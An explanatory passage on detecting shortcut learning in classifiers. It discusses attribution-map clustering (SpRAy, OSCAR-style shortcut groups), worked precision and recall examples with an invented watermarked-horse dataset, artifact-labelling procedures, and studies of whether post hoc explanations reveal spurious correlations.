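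The second and third networks were about equally accurate, but their clusters differed. The mean heatmaps suggested that the network trained on stripped scans relied on the brain mask and on volume. For the third network, the heatmaps highlighted the basal ganglia, small structures near the centre of the brain. One cluster contained only patients and had more relevance on the right side, while another contained mostly healthy people and had equal relevance on both sides.

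The basal ganglia are a small target in a fixed place, so the third network's clusters should have a narrow focus and a high consistency. Yet relying on this region is probably the most legitimate strategy of the three, since patients with Alzheimer's disease often have more iron there. Some caution is still needed because the network was trained to keep its relevance inside the brain, though not specifically in the basal ganglia.

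Consistency also depends on the coordinates. Before Tinauer and colleagues warped the heatmaps onto the template, those of the network for stripped scans formed several groups with relevance in different places. After warping, these groups merged. Tinauer and colleagues warn that such processing may obscure features that depend on position. It seems sensible to cluster the maps both before and after warping, because a tag in the corner of the frame would be most consistent before it and a real anatomical feature would be most consistent after it.

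### Comparing the maps of three models

Seeing where a map points helps little if nobody can recognise what is there. Networks can tell a person's sex from a brain scan, for example, although clinicians generally can't name features that would let them do so reliably. Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR for such cases. It compares the model under audit with two others:

- a baseline model, which learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute, such as sex, is balanced across the labels
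- an attribute model, which learns to predict the attribute itself from the same balanced data

If the audited model uses a shortcut linked to sex, its maps should resemble those of the attribute model in ways that the baseline model does not explain. OSCAR ranks the regions of each image by their attribution and takes each region's median rank over the test set. Like an average heatmap, this median can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images or affects only some of them.

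The shortcut groups that Achara and colleagues proposed in 2026 avoid this by comparing the three models on each image separately. The method divides each attribution map into a grid, usually 56 × 56, averages the scores in each cell, and ranks the cells. Let $u$ be the list of ranks for the audited model, $v$ the list for the attribute model and $w$ the list for the baseline model. The shortcut score is the *partial correlation* of $u$ and $v$ given $w$, meaning the correlation that remains after removing whatever a straight-line fit on $w$ can predict. In terms of the ordinary correlations $r$, it equals

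$$\rho_{\text{sc}} = \frac{r_{uv} - r_{uw}\, r_{vw}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{uw}^2)(1 - r_{vw}^2)}}.$$

The task score $\rho_{\text{task}}$ swaps the roles of $v$ and $w$. It measures the agreement between the audited and baseline models that the attribute model does not explain. If $r_{uv}$ is 0.6 and the other two correlations are 0.5, the shortcut score is 0.47 and the task score is 0.29.

Each score also gives a map, so every image has a shortcut map and a task map. The straight-line fit leaves each cell with a residual for each of the two models, and the method standardises these residuals to $z_1$ and $z_2$. The cell's contribution to the correlation is the product $z_1 z_2$. To make the map, the method keeps positive products and sets negative ones to zero.

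A bright cell in these maps may be one that both models ranked *lower* than expected, because values of −2 and −1.5 contribute 3, just as 2 and 1.5 do. When Achara and colleagues separated the two cases, most of the recognisable structure came from cells that both models ranked higher, while the rest was mostly diffuse or followed the borders and the grid. They caution against treating a positive contribution as evidence that the model used the region.

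Finally, the method joins each image's shortcut map and task map into one list and groups the lists, usually into eight groups. Achara and colleagues tried both k-means and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes every image as a mixture of a few patterns instead of assigning it to a single group. NMF looks for tables $W$ and $H$ without negative entries such that

$$V \approx WH,$$

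where each row of $V$ is one image's list, each row of $H$ is a pattern, and $W$ records how much of each pattern an image contains. An image can then belong 70% to one group and 30% to another.

### Five data sets and their errors

Achara and colleagues tested the groups on two kinds of network, a convolutional one (ResNet) and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The test sets were balanced, unlike the training data. The table breaks down the earlier result on errors by data set and network. Its last two columns show what share of all errors fell within the 20% of images that the NMF groups marked as riskiest:

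| Data set | Task | Suspected attribute | Training images that follow the correlation | Errors found, ViT | Errors found, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair | gender | 90% | 63.5% | 59.3% |
| CheXpert | fluid around the lungs | sex | 90% | 57.1% | 40.2% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 98% | 48.1% | 73.8% |
| Camelyon17 | tumour tissue | medical centre | 97% | 43.4% | 46.2% |
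| ISIC2019 | melanoma | source collection | 80% | 40.2% | 31.5% |

K-means did worse than NMF in all ten cases, but a simpler method usually does better than either. If we skip the grouping and rank the images by their task score, lowest first, the riskiest 20% contain more errors than the NMF selection in nine of the ten cases. For Camelyon17 with the transformer, the share rises from 43.4% to 55.3%. The shortcut score on its own is a poor guide, and in three cases it found fewer errors than a random selection would. (A version of the groups that also includes the negative products slightly outperformed the task score in nine cases.)

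The audited model's errors are therefore mostly on images where its evidence looks unlike the baseline model's. This could mean that the audited model learned a shortcut, or that it failed to learn the task for some other reason. The groups also show where the evidence lies. On the chest X-rays, the shortcut maps highlighted the breast shadow and other areas outside the lungs, which makes sense for a shortcut linked to sex.

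### Masking and suppressing the highlighted regions

Achara and colleagues intervened on the highlighted regions to check whether they affect the model's predictions. They compared accuracy across the four combinations of label and attribute, such as blond men, and measured the gap between the best and the worst. If a shortcut causes the gap, removing the shortcut should narrow it.

In one test, they masked an eighth of the image, choosing the cells with the highest shortcut contributions and avoiding those with the highest task contributions. In another, they left the image unchanged and scaled down the network's internal features at the shortcut locations (suppression). They also tried combining this with scaling up the features at the task locations (amplification). The table shows by how many percentage points the gap narrowed when they used the maps of the NMF groups. A negative number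 means it widened.

| Data set and network | Gap before | Masking shortcut cells | Masking random cells | Suppression | Suppression and amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT | 23.7 | −4.4 | −8.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| CelebA, ResNet | 27.6 | −1.2 | −10.9 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| CheXpert, ViT | 36.9 | 7.3 | −23.2 | 13.8 | 12.8 |
| CheXpert, ResNet | 41.4 | 5.9 | 5.7 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Waterbirds, ViT | 41.6 | −0.9 | −12.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
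| Waterbirds, ResNet | 24.2 | −1.7 | −35.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Camelyon17, ViT | 31.6 | −7.9 | −4.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet | 39.8 | −9.7 | −1.9 | −0.7 | 3.5 |
| ISIC2019, ViT | 38.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | −1.2 | 7.4 |
| ISIC2019, ResNet | 25.0 | −2.2 | −15.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Masking the shortcut cells narrowed the gap in only three of the ten cases, and in one of those, masking random cells did almost as well. Masking the shortcut cells usually did less harm than random masking, but the comparison favors it because the random masks could cover cells the task needs. Masking the task cells reduced accuracy, by as much as 26.5 points on Waterbirds. The researchers don't consider the masking tests conclusive, since a masked image is unlike anything the network saw in training. The result of masking shortcut cells on Waterbirds also has a simpler explanation, which is that covering an eighth of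 the picture leaves most of the water in view.

Suppression worked better on faces and birds, and for one of the two networks on X-rays. The benefit mostly disappeared when the locations to be suppressed were shuffled, so the location seems to matter. On Camelyon17 and ISIC2019, suppression had little effect or made the gap slightly wider.

The combined intervention narrowed the gap in every case, although two of the improvements are too small to distinguish from zero. Its effect is also harder to interpret, because on Camelyon17 with ResNet and ISIC2019 with the transformer, nearly all of the improvement came from amplifying the task regions, so it is weak evidence that the shortcut maps had found the shortcut. The gap also remained large. On the X-rays with the transformer, it fell from 37 to 24 points, compared with 10 for the baseline model.

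These experiments support the case against averaging. When Achara and colleagues repeated the combined intervention with a single map for the whole data set, as in OSCAR, the gap narrowed less in all ten cases than it had with the group maps.

The user needs to know which attribute to suspect, have labels for it, and have enough balanced data to train a reference model with reduced bias. Someone with all of this can already measure the gap directly, so the method is mainly useful for locating a shortcut that the user already suspects. The reference model can also remain biased, as on Camelyon17, where the ResNet baseline still had a gap of 28 points. If the baseline uses the shortcut too, the partial correlation removes some of the evidence it is meant to reveal.

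### Artifacts without a focus, and valid features with one

Achara and colleagues offer a plausible reason why suppression worked poorly on Camelyon17 and ISIC2019. Medical centres and source collections differ in staining, colour calibration, scanner and texture, which affect the entire image. Such an artifact has no narrow focus, so there is no region to suppress. It may even look legitimate, because relevance on a stained tumour could come from the stain or from the cells.

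Low focus is therefore not evidence that a model is free of shortcuts. For diffuse artifacts, it makes more sense to check whether clusters correspond to data sources, or to cluster the relevance of the model's internal concepts.

Comparing the map with an outline of the object gives more information than focus alone. In Waterbirds, the bird covers 13.4% of the image on average. When Achara and colleagues took the top 10% of cells in the maps for the whole data set, 57.5% of the task cells were on the bird, compared with 7.9% of the shortcut cells. The comparison requires outlines, and it can't catch an artifact that lies on the object.

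The opposite error is to flag a valid feature because it is small and always in the same place. This is likely whenever the images are aligned. In CelebA, the faces are in roughly the same position, so a model that correctly uses hair to judge hair colour will focus on the top of every picture. The basal ganglia are a medical example of a valid feature in a fixed place. In Camelyon17, the label refers only to the central region of each image. A network that correctly used this region would have a narrow focus and high consistency, while a network that recognised the medical centre by its stain might have neither.

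## How well do these indicators find artifacts that are known to be there?

Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 photographs show horses, and we know that 225 of the 2,000 carry a watermark. A clustering of the network's activations gives four groups. (The numbers are invented.)

| Cluster | Horses | Others | Share of all images | Label purity | Focus | Watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 760 | 20 | 39% | 0.97 | 0.35 | 15 |
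| B | 200 | 10 | 10.5% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 210 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 1.5% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 970 | 49% | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0 |

Suppose a rule flags any cluster that contains fewer than 15% of the images, has a label purity of at least 0.95 and has an average focus of at least 0.7. The rule flags B and C, but only B is a correct detection, since every image in it has the watermark. C consists of close-ups of horses' heads, which are a valid reason to answer "horse".

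The result looks better if we count images instead of clusters. *Precision* is the share of flagged images that contain the artifact, here 210 of 240, or 87.5%. *Recall* is the share of all images with the artifact that the rule flags, here 210 of 225, or 93%. Flagging images at random would give a precision of 11%. The *artifact purity* of a cluster is the share of its images that contain the artifact. It is 1 for B, 0 for C and D, and 0.02 for A.

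If we raise the purity threshold from 0.95 to 0.96, the rule flags only cluster C, which is harmless, and both precision and recall fall to zero. All four clusters meet the purity condition at 0.95, but the higher threshold excludes B, the cluster we wanted to find. B has the lowest purity because ten of its watermarked pictures show something other than a horse. One more such picture would lower its purity to 0.948, and the rule would miss B even at 0.95.

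The focus values come from activation maps, so even a correct flag doesn't show that the watermark affects the network's answer.

### Combining size, purity and focus

A limited search of recent papers found no published score that combines size, purity and focus. Size comes from work on defences against backdoors, purity from work on evaluating clusterings, and focus from work on evaluating heatmaps. The rule above is only an illustration, and someone who knew the answer chose its thresholds.

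The nearest match is a score in *HOLE* (2025), a method for visualising how a network's activations join into groups as one links examples at larger and larger distances. It combines the purity $P$ of a clustering with its homogeneity $H$, the share of examples that lie in the cluster holding most of their class:

$$Q = 0.7\,P + 0.3\,H.$$

For the four clusters above, $P$ is 0.98 and $H$ is 0.865, so $Q$ is about 0.95. If we merge A, B and C into a single horse cluster, $P$ stays the same but $H$ and $Q$ both rise to 0.98. The score is therefore higher for the clustering that hides the watermark. This is not a criticism of *HOLE*, which uses the score to choose the distance at which to draw its plots. But a shortcut often splits a class into several clusters, and a measure of how well clusters match classes rewards merging the clusters we need to keep separate.

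A rule that requires all three conditions also misses any artifact that fails even one of them. A colour cast over the whole picture fails the focus condition, a watermark on most of a large class fails the size condition, and the people in the pictures of six kinds of fish would fail the purity condition. Flagging every cluster that meets at least one condition would not help in the horse example, because it would flag all four clusters. It seems more sensible to rank the clusters by each indicator separately and look at the top few in each list.

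### What a sound test needs

To learn how often an indicator is right, we need models whose shortcuts we already know. When we plant an artifact, we know which images contain it, but the model may not use it. In the experiment with coloured digits, the networks for 2 and 4 barely learned the colour. Researchers therefore have to check each model, for instance by adding the artifact to images of other classes and counting how many answers change.

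Some of the models should not use the artifact, even though it is in their training data. One way to encourage this is to make the artifact equally common in every class. If an indicator flags the artifact in these models too, it detects artifacts but cannot show which ones a model uses.

The test also needs controls, which are models trained on the same data without the artifact, because clean classes can look suspicious too, as Xiang and colleagues found with Activation Clustering. Researchers should set the thresholds before they see the results, preferably using other data.

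Finally, they should repeat the training with several random seeds and report all the runs, because a detector that finds a planted artifact only 55% of the time still has a 5% chance of finding five out of five.

It also helps to score finding the right cluster separately from labelling the right images. In the horse example, a person who looked at both flagged clusters would dismiss C and keep B. Precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 93%, because nobody would have reason to check A for the fifteen watermarked images there.

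B is enough to show that there is a watermark. But suppose the fifteen images in A all show horses, and the developers delete B and retrain the network. The watermark would be much rarer, but it would appear only on horses, whereas before it also appeared on ten pictures without horses.

### Ten exceptions among 500 images

Delzer and Bender tested the labelling task. Most methods for correcting a shortcut need to know which images contain the misleading feature, and the researchers wanted to find out whether SpRAy could supply those labels. They used five data sets with two classes each:

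| Data set | Task | Misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | is a small square bright or dark? | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | is the person smiling? | how opaque an added watermark is |
| CelebA Blond | is the person blond? | gender |
| Camelyon17 | does the tissue contain a tumour? | hospital, visible as a colour cast |
| Follicles | how mature is an ovarian follicle? | size of the follicle |

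For the first four, they selected 1,000 images, 500 per class. In the "symmetric" version, 98% of the images in each class had the feature value that went with that class, and 2% had the other value. In the "asymmetric" version, one class was split 98 to 2 and the other evenly. Each rare group had ten images, eight for training and two for validation. Follicles was too small to resample this way, so they kept its 1,507 images and its natural correlation.

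Most of the resulting models clearly relied on the feature. On Squares and Smiling, accuracy on the combination of class and feature where the models did worst was between 1% and 12%. The models for Blond relied less on gender, and their accuracies on the worst combination were 38% and 41%.

SpRAy's labels were good for Squares and much worse elsewhere. Delzer and Bender report what share of each group found by SpRAy had the right label, which is precision. Combining this with the group sizes also gives recall:

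| Rare group of ten images | Images SpRAy assigned to it | Of these, correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric: dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Squares, symmetric: bright square, bright background | 11 | 9 | 82% | 90% |
| Squares, asymmetric: bright square, dark background | 9 | 9 | 100% | 90% |
| Smiling, symmetric: not smiling, bold watermark | 30 | 6 | 20% | 60% |
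| Smiling, symmetric: smiling, faint watermark | 12 | 7 | 58% | 70% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric: tumour, rarer hospital | 11 | 8 | 73% | 80% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric: tumour, rarer hospital | 11 | 9 | 82% | 90% |

The researchers got no usable labels for either version of Blond, for asymmetric Smiling, or for the healthy tissue in symmetric Camelyon17. On Follicles, precision in the four groups ranged from 63% to 97%.

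They attribute much of the trouble to the tiny groups, whose few members may have too little in common to form a cluster. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. In asymmetric Camelyon17, the two hospitals each supplied half of the healthy tissue, and SpRAy still labelled only 67% of those images correctly, where guessing would get about 50%. Weak reliance might explain the failure on Blond, because a model that makes little use of gender leaves little for SpRAy to detect, but it can't explain the failure on asymmetric Smiling, where the model got only 1% of the rare group right.

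These results are also probably better than an ordinary user would get. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots. They tried many layers and settings first, and they knew which feature they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the clusters. They also trained only one model for each version and did not report results for clean controls, so we can't tell from this experiment how often SpRAy raises a false alarm.

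### How wrong labels affect a correction

Delzer and Bender then used the labels to correct the models, which shows how much the errors matter in practice. They compared four methods that need labels:

- DFR retrains the last layer on a small set in which all four groups are the same size.
- Group DRO continues the training but gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the activations that corresponds to the misleading feature and removes it.
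- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and retrains the model to be less sensitive to it.

The table gives the accuracy on test images, averaged over the four groups. In each pair, the first number is for true labels and the second for SpRAy's:

| Data set | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
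| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

SpRAy's labels gave a worse result than the true labels in 14 of the 20 comparisons. On average, the corrections gained 10.6 points with true labels and 7.8 with SpRAy's, or about three quarters as much. But this average leaves out the data sets for which SpRAy produced no labels. In one case, RR-ClArC on Follicles, correcting the model with SpRAy's labels was worse than not correcting it.

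Chance accounts for some of these differences. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect, yet RR-ClArC did 7 points better with them than with the true labels. The researchers chose among many settings by average group accuracy on the validation images. Each rare group had only two validation images, so classifying one of them differently changes the average by 12.5 points.

Wrong labels make this choice even less reliable. On Smiling, the RR-ClArC model that ranked twelfth on the validation images would have done about as well on the test images as the best model corrected with true labels. SpRAy's labels were good enough to produce this correction, but the model ranked no higher because SpRAy had mislabelled some of the validation images.

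A fifth method, CFKD, needs no such labels. It had the highest average accuracy on four of these five data sets when the other methods used SpRAy's labels, and on three when they used the true ones. CFKD generates altered images that change the model's answer, and a teacher then checks whether the right answer has changed too. In the experiment, a model trained on balanced data served as the teacher in place of a human expert, so CFKD also had information that someone facing an unknown shortcut would lack.

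### Laughter, wind and a clock

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) built a test with more of the safeguards described above. Their method groups explanations with language models instead of clustering numbers, so the results don't measure how well any cluster statistic works. But the test design would also suit cluster methods.

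The researchers paired each of five sound classes with another sound that often occurs alongside it, such as applause with laughter. They made two data sets for each pair. For example, all the applause clips in one data set also contained laughter, while none did in the other. The remaining classes used the same clips in both. The researchers trained a classifier on each of the ten data sets, then tested the five trained with the extra sound on clips with and without it.

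To find out which sounds a classifier relies on, the method silences parts of a clip, records how the output changes, and keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe these fragments. A language model then takes the descriptions of 30 clips per class and lists up to five concepts that recur in that class but not in the others. The method reports a concept if it was listed from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio-language models.

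The scores below average the recall on the class and the recall on everything else. All the classifiers in the table were trained with the extra sound:

| Class | Extra sound | Score with it | Score without it | Concepts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | laughter, applause |
| Dog | clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |
| Bird | wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | chirping, continuous sound |
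| Car | male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | speaking, water splashing |

Four of the scores fell significantly without the extra sound, so Bolaños and colleagues conclude that the models had learned four of the five shortcuts. The dog classifier apparently ignored the clock, which made it a useful control. The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. For the bird classifier, it reported only a "continuous sound". This is a miss under the researchers' scoring, although someone who listened to the clips might well recognise the wind.

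The evidence is also weakest for the wind shortcut. The clips with and without the extra sound are different recordings, so one set may be easier to classify. The windy bird clips do seem easier, because even the classifier trained without wind did better on them, scoring 0.85 against 0.76 on the clips without wind. That accounts for perhaps half of the drop. For applause, the same comparison strengthens the evidence for a shortcut, because the classifier trained without laughter did worse on the clips with laughter.

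Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms for the six models that had not learned a shortcut, meaning that the method never listed the paired sound for any of them. It did list other concepts. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, it listed "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" as well as applause. The scoring only checked that the list included the intended class, so extra concepts were not penalized.

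A user who didn't know the answer would have had to investigate each of these. The researchers trace the beep to music that the method had cut off abruptly, and they take such finds as evidence that the method can discover unexpected shortcuts. But they did not test whether the classifier relies on music or crowd noise, so we can't tell whether these are discoveries or false alarms. Even if we accept the count of zero false alarms, six models are too few to estimate the rate well. A method with a false-alarm rate of 39% would produce none on six models about 5% of the time.

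Requiring three models to agree involves the same trade-off as the thresholds in the horse example. One of the six models, Audio Flamingo Next, identified the wind, but the rule discarded its answer because the others had not. On its own, this model would have found all four shortcuts. Qwen3-Omni alone would have given only two of the five expected answers, and one can't know in advance which model to trust.

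### From a flagged cluster to labels for a whole data set

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, offer a way to find the images that a cluster misses, like the fifteen in cluster A. They treat the cluster as a starting point:

1. A method such as SpRAy or PCX suggests a group of unusual images, and a person decides whether they share an artifact.
2. The images in the group get the label "artifact", and all the others provisionally get "no artifact".
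3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations at some layer. Its weights form a direction $h$ that represents the artifact.
4. Each image $x$ with activations $a(x)$ gets the score $s = h^\top a(x)$.
5. A person checks the highest-scoring images among those labelled "no artifact" and corrects their labels.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the labels stop changing.

If the activations have two dimensions and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), an image with activations (5, 10) scores 11 and one with (5, 0) scores 3. The person would check the first image before the second. This saves a lot of work when the artifact is rare, because most images never need checking.

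Pahde and colleagues applied the approach to skin images, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs). Some artifacts were real, such as rulers, band-aids and pacemakers. They planted others: a black circle like the view through a microscope, a timestamp, extra brightness, and a burst of static in one channel of the ECG. They added the planted artifacts to every test example and confirmed that the models used them. For one type of network, ResNet50, accuracy fell from 87% to 28% with the circle, from 97% to 60% with the timestamp and from 81% to 42% with the brightness.

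AUROC and average precision measure how well the scores separate images with the artifact from images without it. Average precision goes down the ranked list and averages the precision at each image that has the artifact. At the third of ResNet50's four main blocks, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for six artifacts, and the average precision was between 0.83 and 1.00.

Average precision is more informative than AUROC for rare artifacts. In another network, VGG16, the AUROC for the timestamp was 0.98 at both the tenth and thirteenth convolutional layers, but average precision fell from 0.74 to 0.43. If 20 of 1,000 images have a timestamp, an AUROC of 0.98 means that, on average, about 20 clean images rank above each timestamped one, and the person checking has to look through those too.

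The choice of layer mattered here too. For pacemakers, average precision in VGG16 was 0.16 at the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 at the tenth.

These are good results for the ranking, but they don't test the whole procedure. Pahde and colleagues appear to have fitted the directions using artifact labels they already had, then tested them on new images. A user would start with one flagged cluster, which may contain mistakes or show only the most obvious form of the artifact. For example, a direction fitted to large, dark rulers might rank small or faint ones too low for anyone to check. A useful test would start from an actual SpRAy cluster and measure how many artifact images the procedure finds and how many images a person has to inspect.

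The step that finds the cluster has been tested less precisely. Pahde and colleagues conclude that they detected all the artifacts they considered, but no single method found them all. The images with rulers were scattered when the researchers clustered ordinary heatmaps, and formed a group only when they clustered relevance from a deeper layer. The static was on half the ECGs in its class. Those recordings formed a clear group in SpRAy but were not outliers, so a search for outliers would have missed them. PCX, which also describes typical decisions, gave the static its own prototype. The researchers knew what to look for in each plot, and they don't count how many other groups a user would have had to rule out.

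### What planted artifacts leave untested

Planted artifacts tend to be easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually add the same pattern to each image, often in the same place, and make it common enough for the model to learn. A real artifact may vary from image to image or have no clear boundary. Such variation, along with very small groups, may explain why SpRAy's labels were so poor in the Smiling experiment, where the watermark was in every picture and varied continuously from faint to bold. Delzer and Bender had expected SpRAy to do well because it had found another watermark, a source tag, in the horse pictures.

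We also don't always know which part of a planted artifact the model uses. The networks that learned the microscope circle mostly responded to its edge, although Pahde and colleagues had marked the whole black area as the artifact. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the edge would score badly against their mask.

Nobody has a full list of the artifacts in a real data set, so we can't calculate recall. People can inspect the flagged clusters and work out how many were flagged correctly, but that doesn't tell us how many shortcuts every method has missed. Recall on planted artifacts is a poor substitute if the real ones are subtler.

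An incomplete list of known artifacts can also make a detector look worse than it is. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy grouped some Camelyon17 images by a black bar across the picture instead of by hospital. In their sample, the bar appeared only on healthy tissue. In Blond, SpRAy often grouped faces by background colour. Both groupings count as failures in an experiment about hospitals and gender, but either feature could be a shortcut that the model had learned. The researchers had no labels for these features and did not pursue them.

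The labels for known artifacts are incomplete. When Pahde and colleagues looked at images that scored high for rulers or pacemakers but had no such label, they found rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed. An evaluation against the existing labels would count each of these as a mistake by the detector.

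## Does a flagged cluster prove that the model relies on the artifact?

A flagged cluster does not prove that the model relies on the artifact, because two models can have identical clusters, with the same sizes, label purities and activation focus, even though only one uses the artifact.

### Two models with the same clusters

We can split a network into early layers $h$, which turn a picture $x$ into activations, and a read-out $g$, which turns the activations into an answer:

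$$f(x) = g(h(x)).$$

Cluster size, label purity and activation focus depend only on $h(x)$ and the labels that people gave the pictures, so they stay the same if we replace the read-out $g$ with one that ignores the artifact.

Take the watermarked horses from the invented set of 2,000 photographs. Suppose the early layers compute two numbers for each picture. The number $s$ is 1 if the picture shows the shape of a horse and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is 1 if it has a watermark and 0 otherwise. Here are two read-outs that turn these numbers into a probability of "horse", using the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

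$$g_{\text{watermark}} = \sigma(1.80\,s + 3.14\,m - 2), \qquad g_{\text{shape}} = \sigma(4.75\,s + 0.19\,m - 2).$$

| Picture | Watermark model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| Horse with a watermark | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The same horse, watermark painted out | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Another animal | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| The same animal, watermark pasted in | 0.76 | 0.14 |

Painting out the watermark lowers the mean horse probability from 0.95 to 0.45 in the watermark model, but only to 0.94 in the shape model. Both models use the same early layers, so an indicator that flags the watermark cluster in one must also flag it in the other.

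Something similar happens with real networks. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained the language model BERT to recognise toxic comments. They measured its accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight groups of people, such as Muslims or women. The lowest of these sixteen accuracies was 59.0%. They then froze the early layers and refitted only the read-out, using data that balanced the suspicious patterns against the labels, and the lowest accuracy rose to 71.8%. Worst-case accuracy is not a direct measure of reliance, but the model's behaviour clearly changed, even though any clusters of the frozen activations would have been identical before and after.

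A flagged cluster can't prove that the model relies on the artifact, but it can still be evidence. Early layers and the read-out are normally trained together, and training can filter out features that the read-out doesn't use, as it did with the artificial lens in the skin-lesion experiment. A distinct watermark cluster just before the output is therefore stronger evidence of reliance than one in an early layer.

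One cannot always find a read-out that ignores an artifact and still does the task well. When Ravuru and Srivastava refitted only BERT's read-out on a task about logical relations between sentences, accuracy fell by 3.4 points and the model did not become more robust. They suggest that the relevant patterns were spread across all three classes, so that reweighting frozen activations could not correct for them.

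### Do attribution maps escape the argument?

Attribution maps do depend on the read-out, because methods like LRP start from the output. They should give the watermark a large score in the watermark model and almost none in the shape model, so clusters of the maps should differ too. This worked for the source tag on the horse pictures, where SpRAy found tag clusters for the Fisher vector classifier but not for the neural network. But it works in general only if the maps reliably reflect what the model relies on.

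*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To check what each model had learned, they added the artifact to images that the model had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the prediction changed to the artifact's class. They kept models where this happened more than 85% of the time, and compared them with models where it happened less than 10% of the time for every artifact and class.

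They then computed heatmaps with four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each pixel. To compare two maps they used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. The table shows the range over the four methods when the artifact was the tag. The "ideal map" puts all its weight on the tag:

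| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the tag vs ideal map, tagged images | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Model that ignores the tag vs ideal map, tagged images | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Model that uses the tag vs model that ignores it, untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The top row shows that the heatmaps highlight the tag when a model uses it, provided someone looks at the right images. But the second row shows that they also highlight the tag when the model ignores it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more for the model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the model that used it (0.71). All four methods were poor at revealing reliance on the blurred background.

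The bottom row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this user would get no warning from the maps. The numbers are hard to interpret, though, because many count as weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the maps did differ. We would also need to know how much the maps of two sound models differ.

Clustering should help a user find a tag they don't know about, but it doesn't prevent false alarms. If the maps highlight a tag that the model doesn't use, SpRAy will group those maps just as readily. Adebayo and colleagues tested neither LRP nor clustering, so we can't apply their numbers to SpRAy. But in the coloured-digit experiment, which did use LRP, the digit 1 similarly had a high separability score even though the colour rarely caused misclassifications.

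### Can people use the explanations?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants knew about possible artifacts and others did not. For a model that relied on an artifact, the median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Participants not told about artifacts | Participants told about artifacts |
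|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who knew about possible artifacts and saw concept scores, which I describe below, tended to reject the model. Still, among people who had not been told about artifacts, those with heatmaps gave the sound model a median of 4 and the defective one a median of 3. That difference is useful for choosing between two models, but a median of 3 would not keep a defective model out of a hospital.

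Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 models that used a planted artifact and 100 that did not, then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on 60 models it had not seen. With heatmaps, the classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time on one set of simple computer-drawn shapes and 99 to 100% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it was right at least 98% of the time even for images that lacked the artifact and came from unaffected classes, although people could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

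They also criticised structural similarity as a measure. In one demonstration, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, while a perfect explanation scored 1.000. The absolute values in Adebayo's experiment may therefore mean little, but comparing the top two rows of the table still makes sense.

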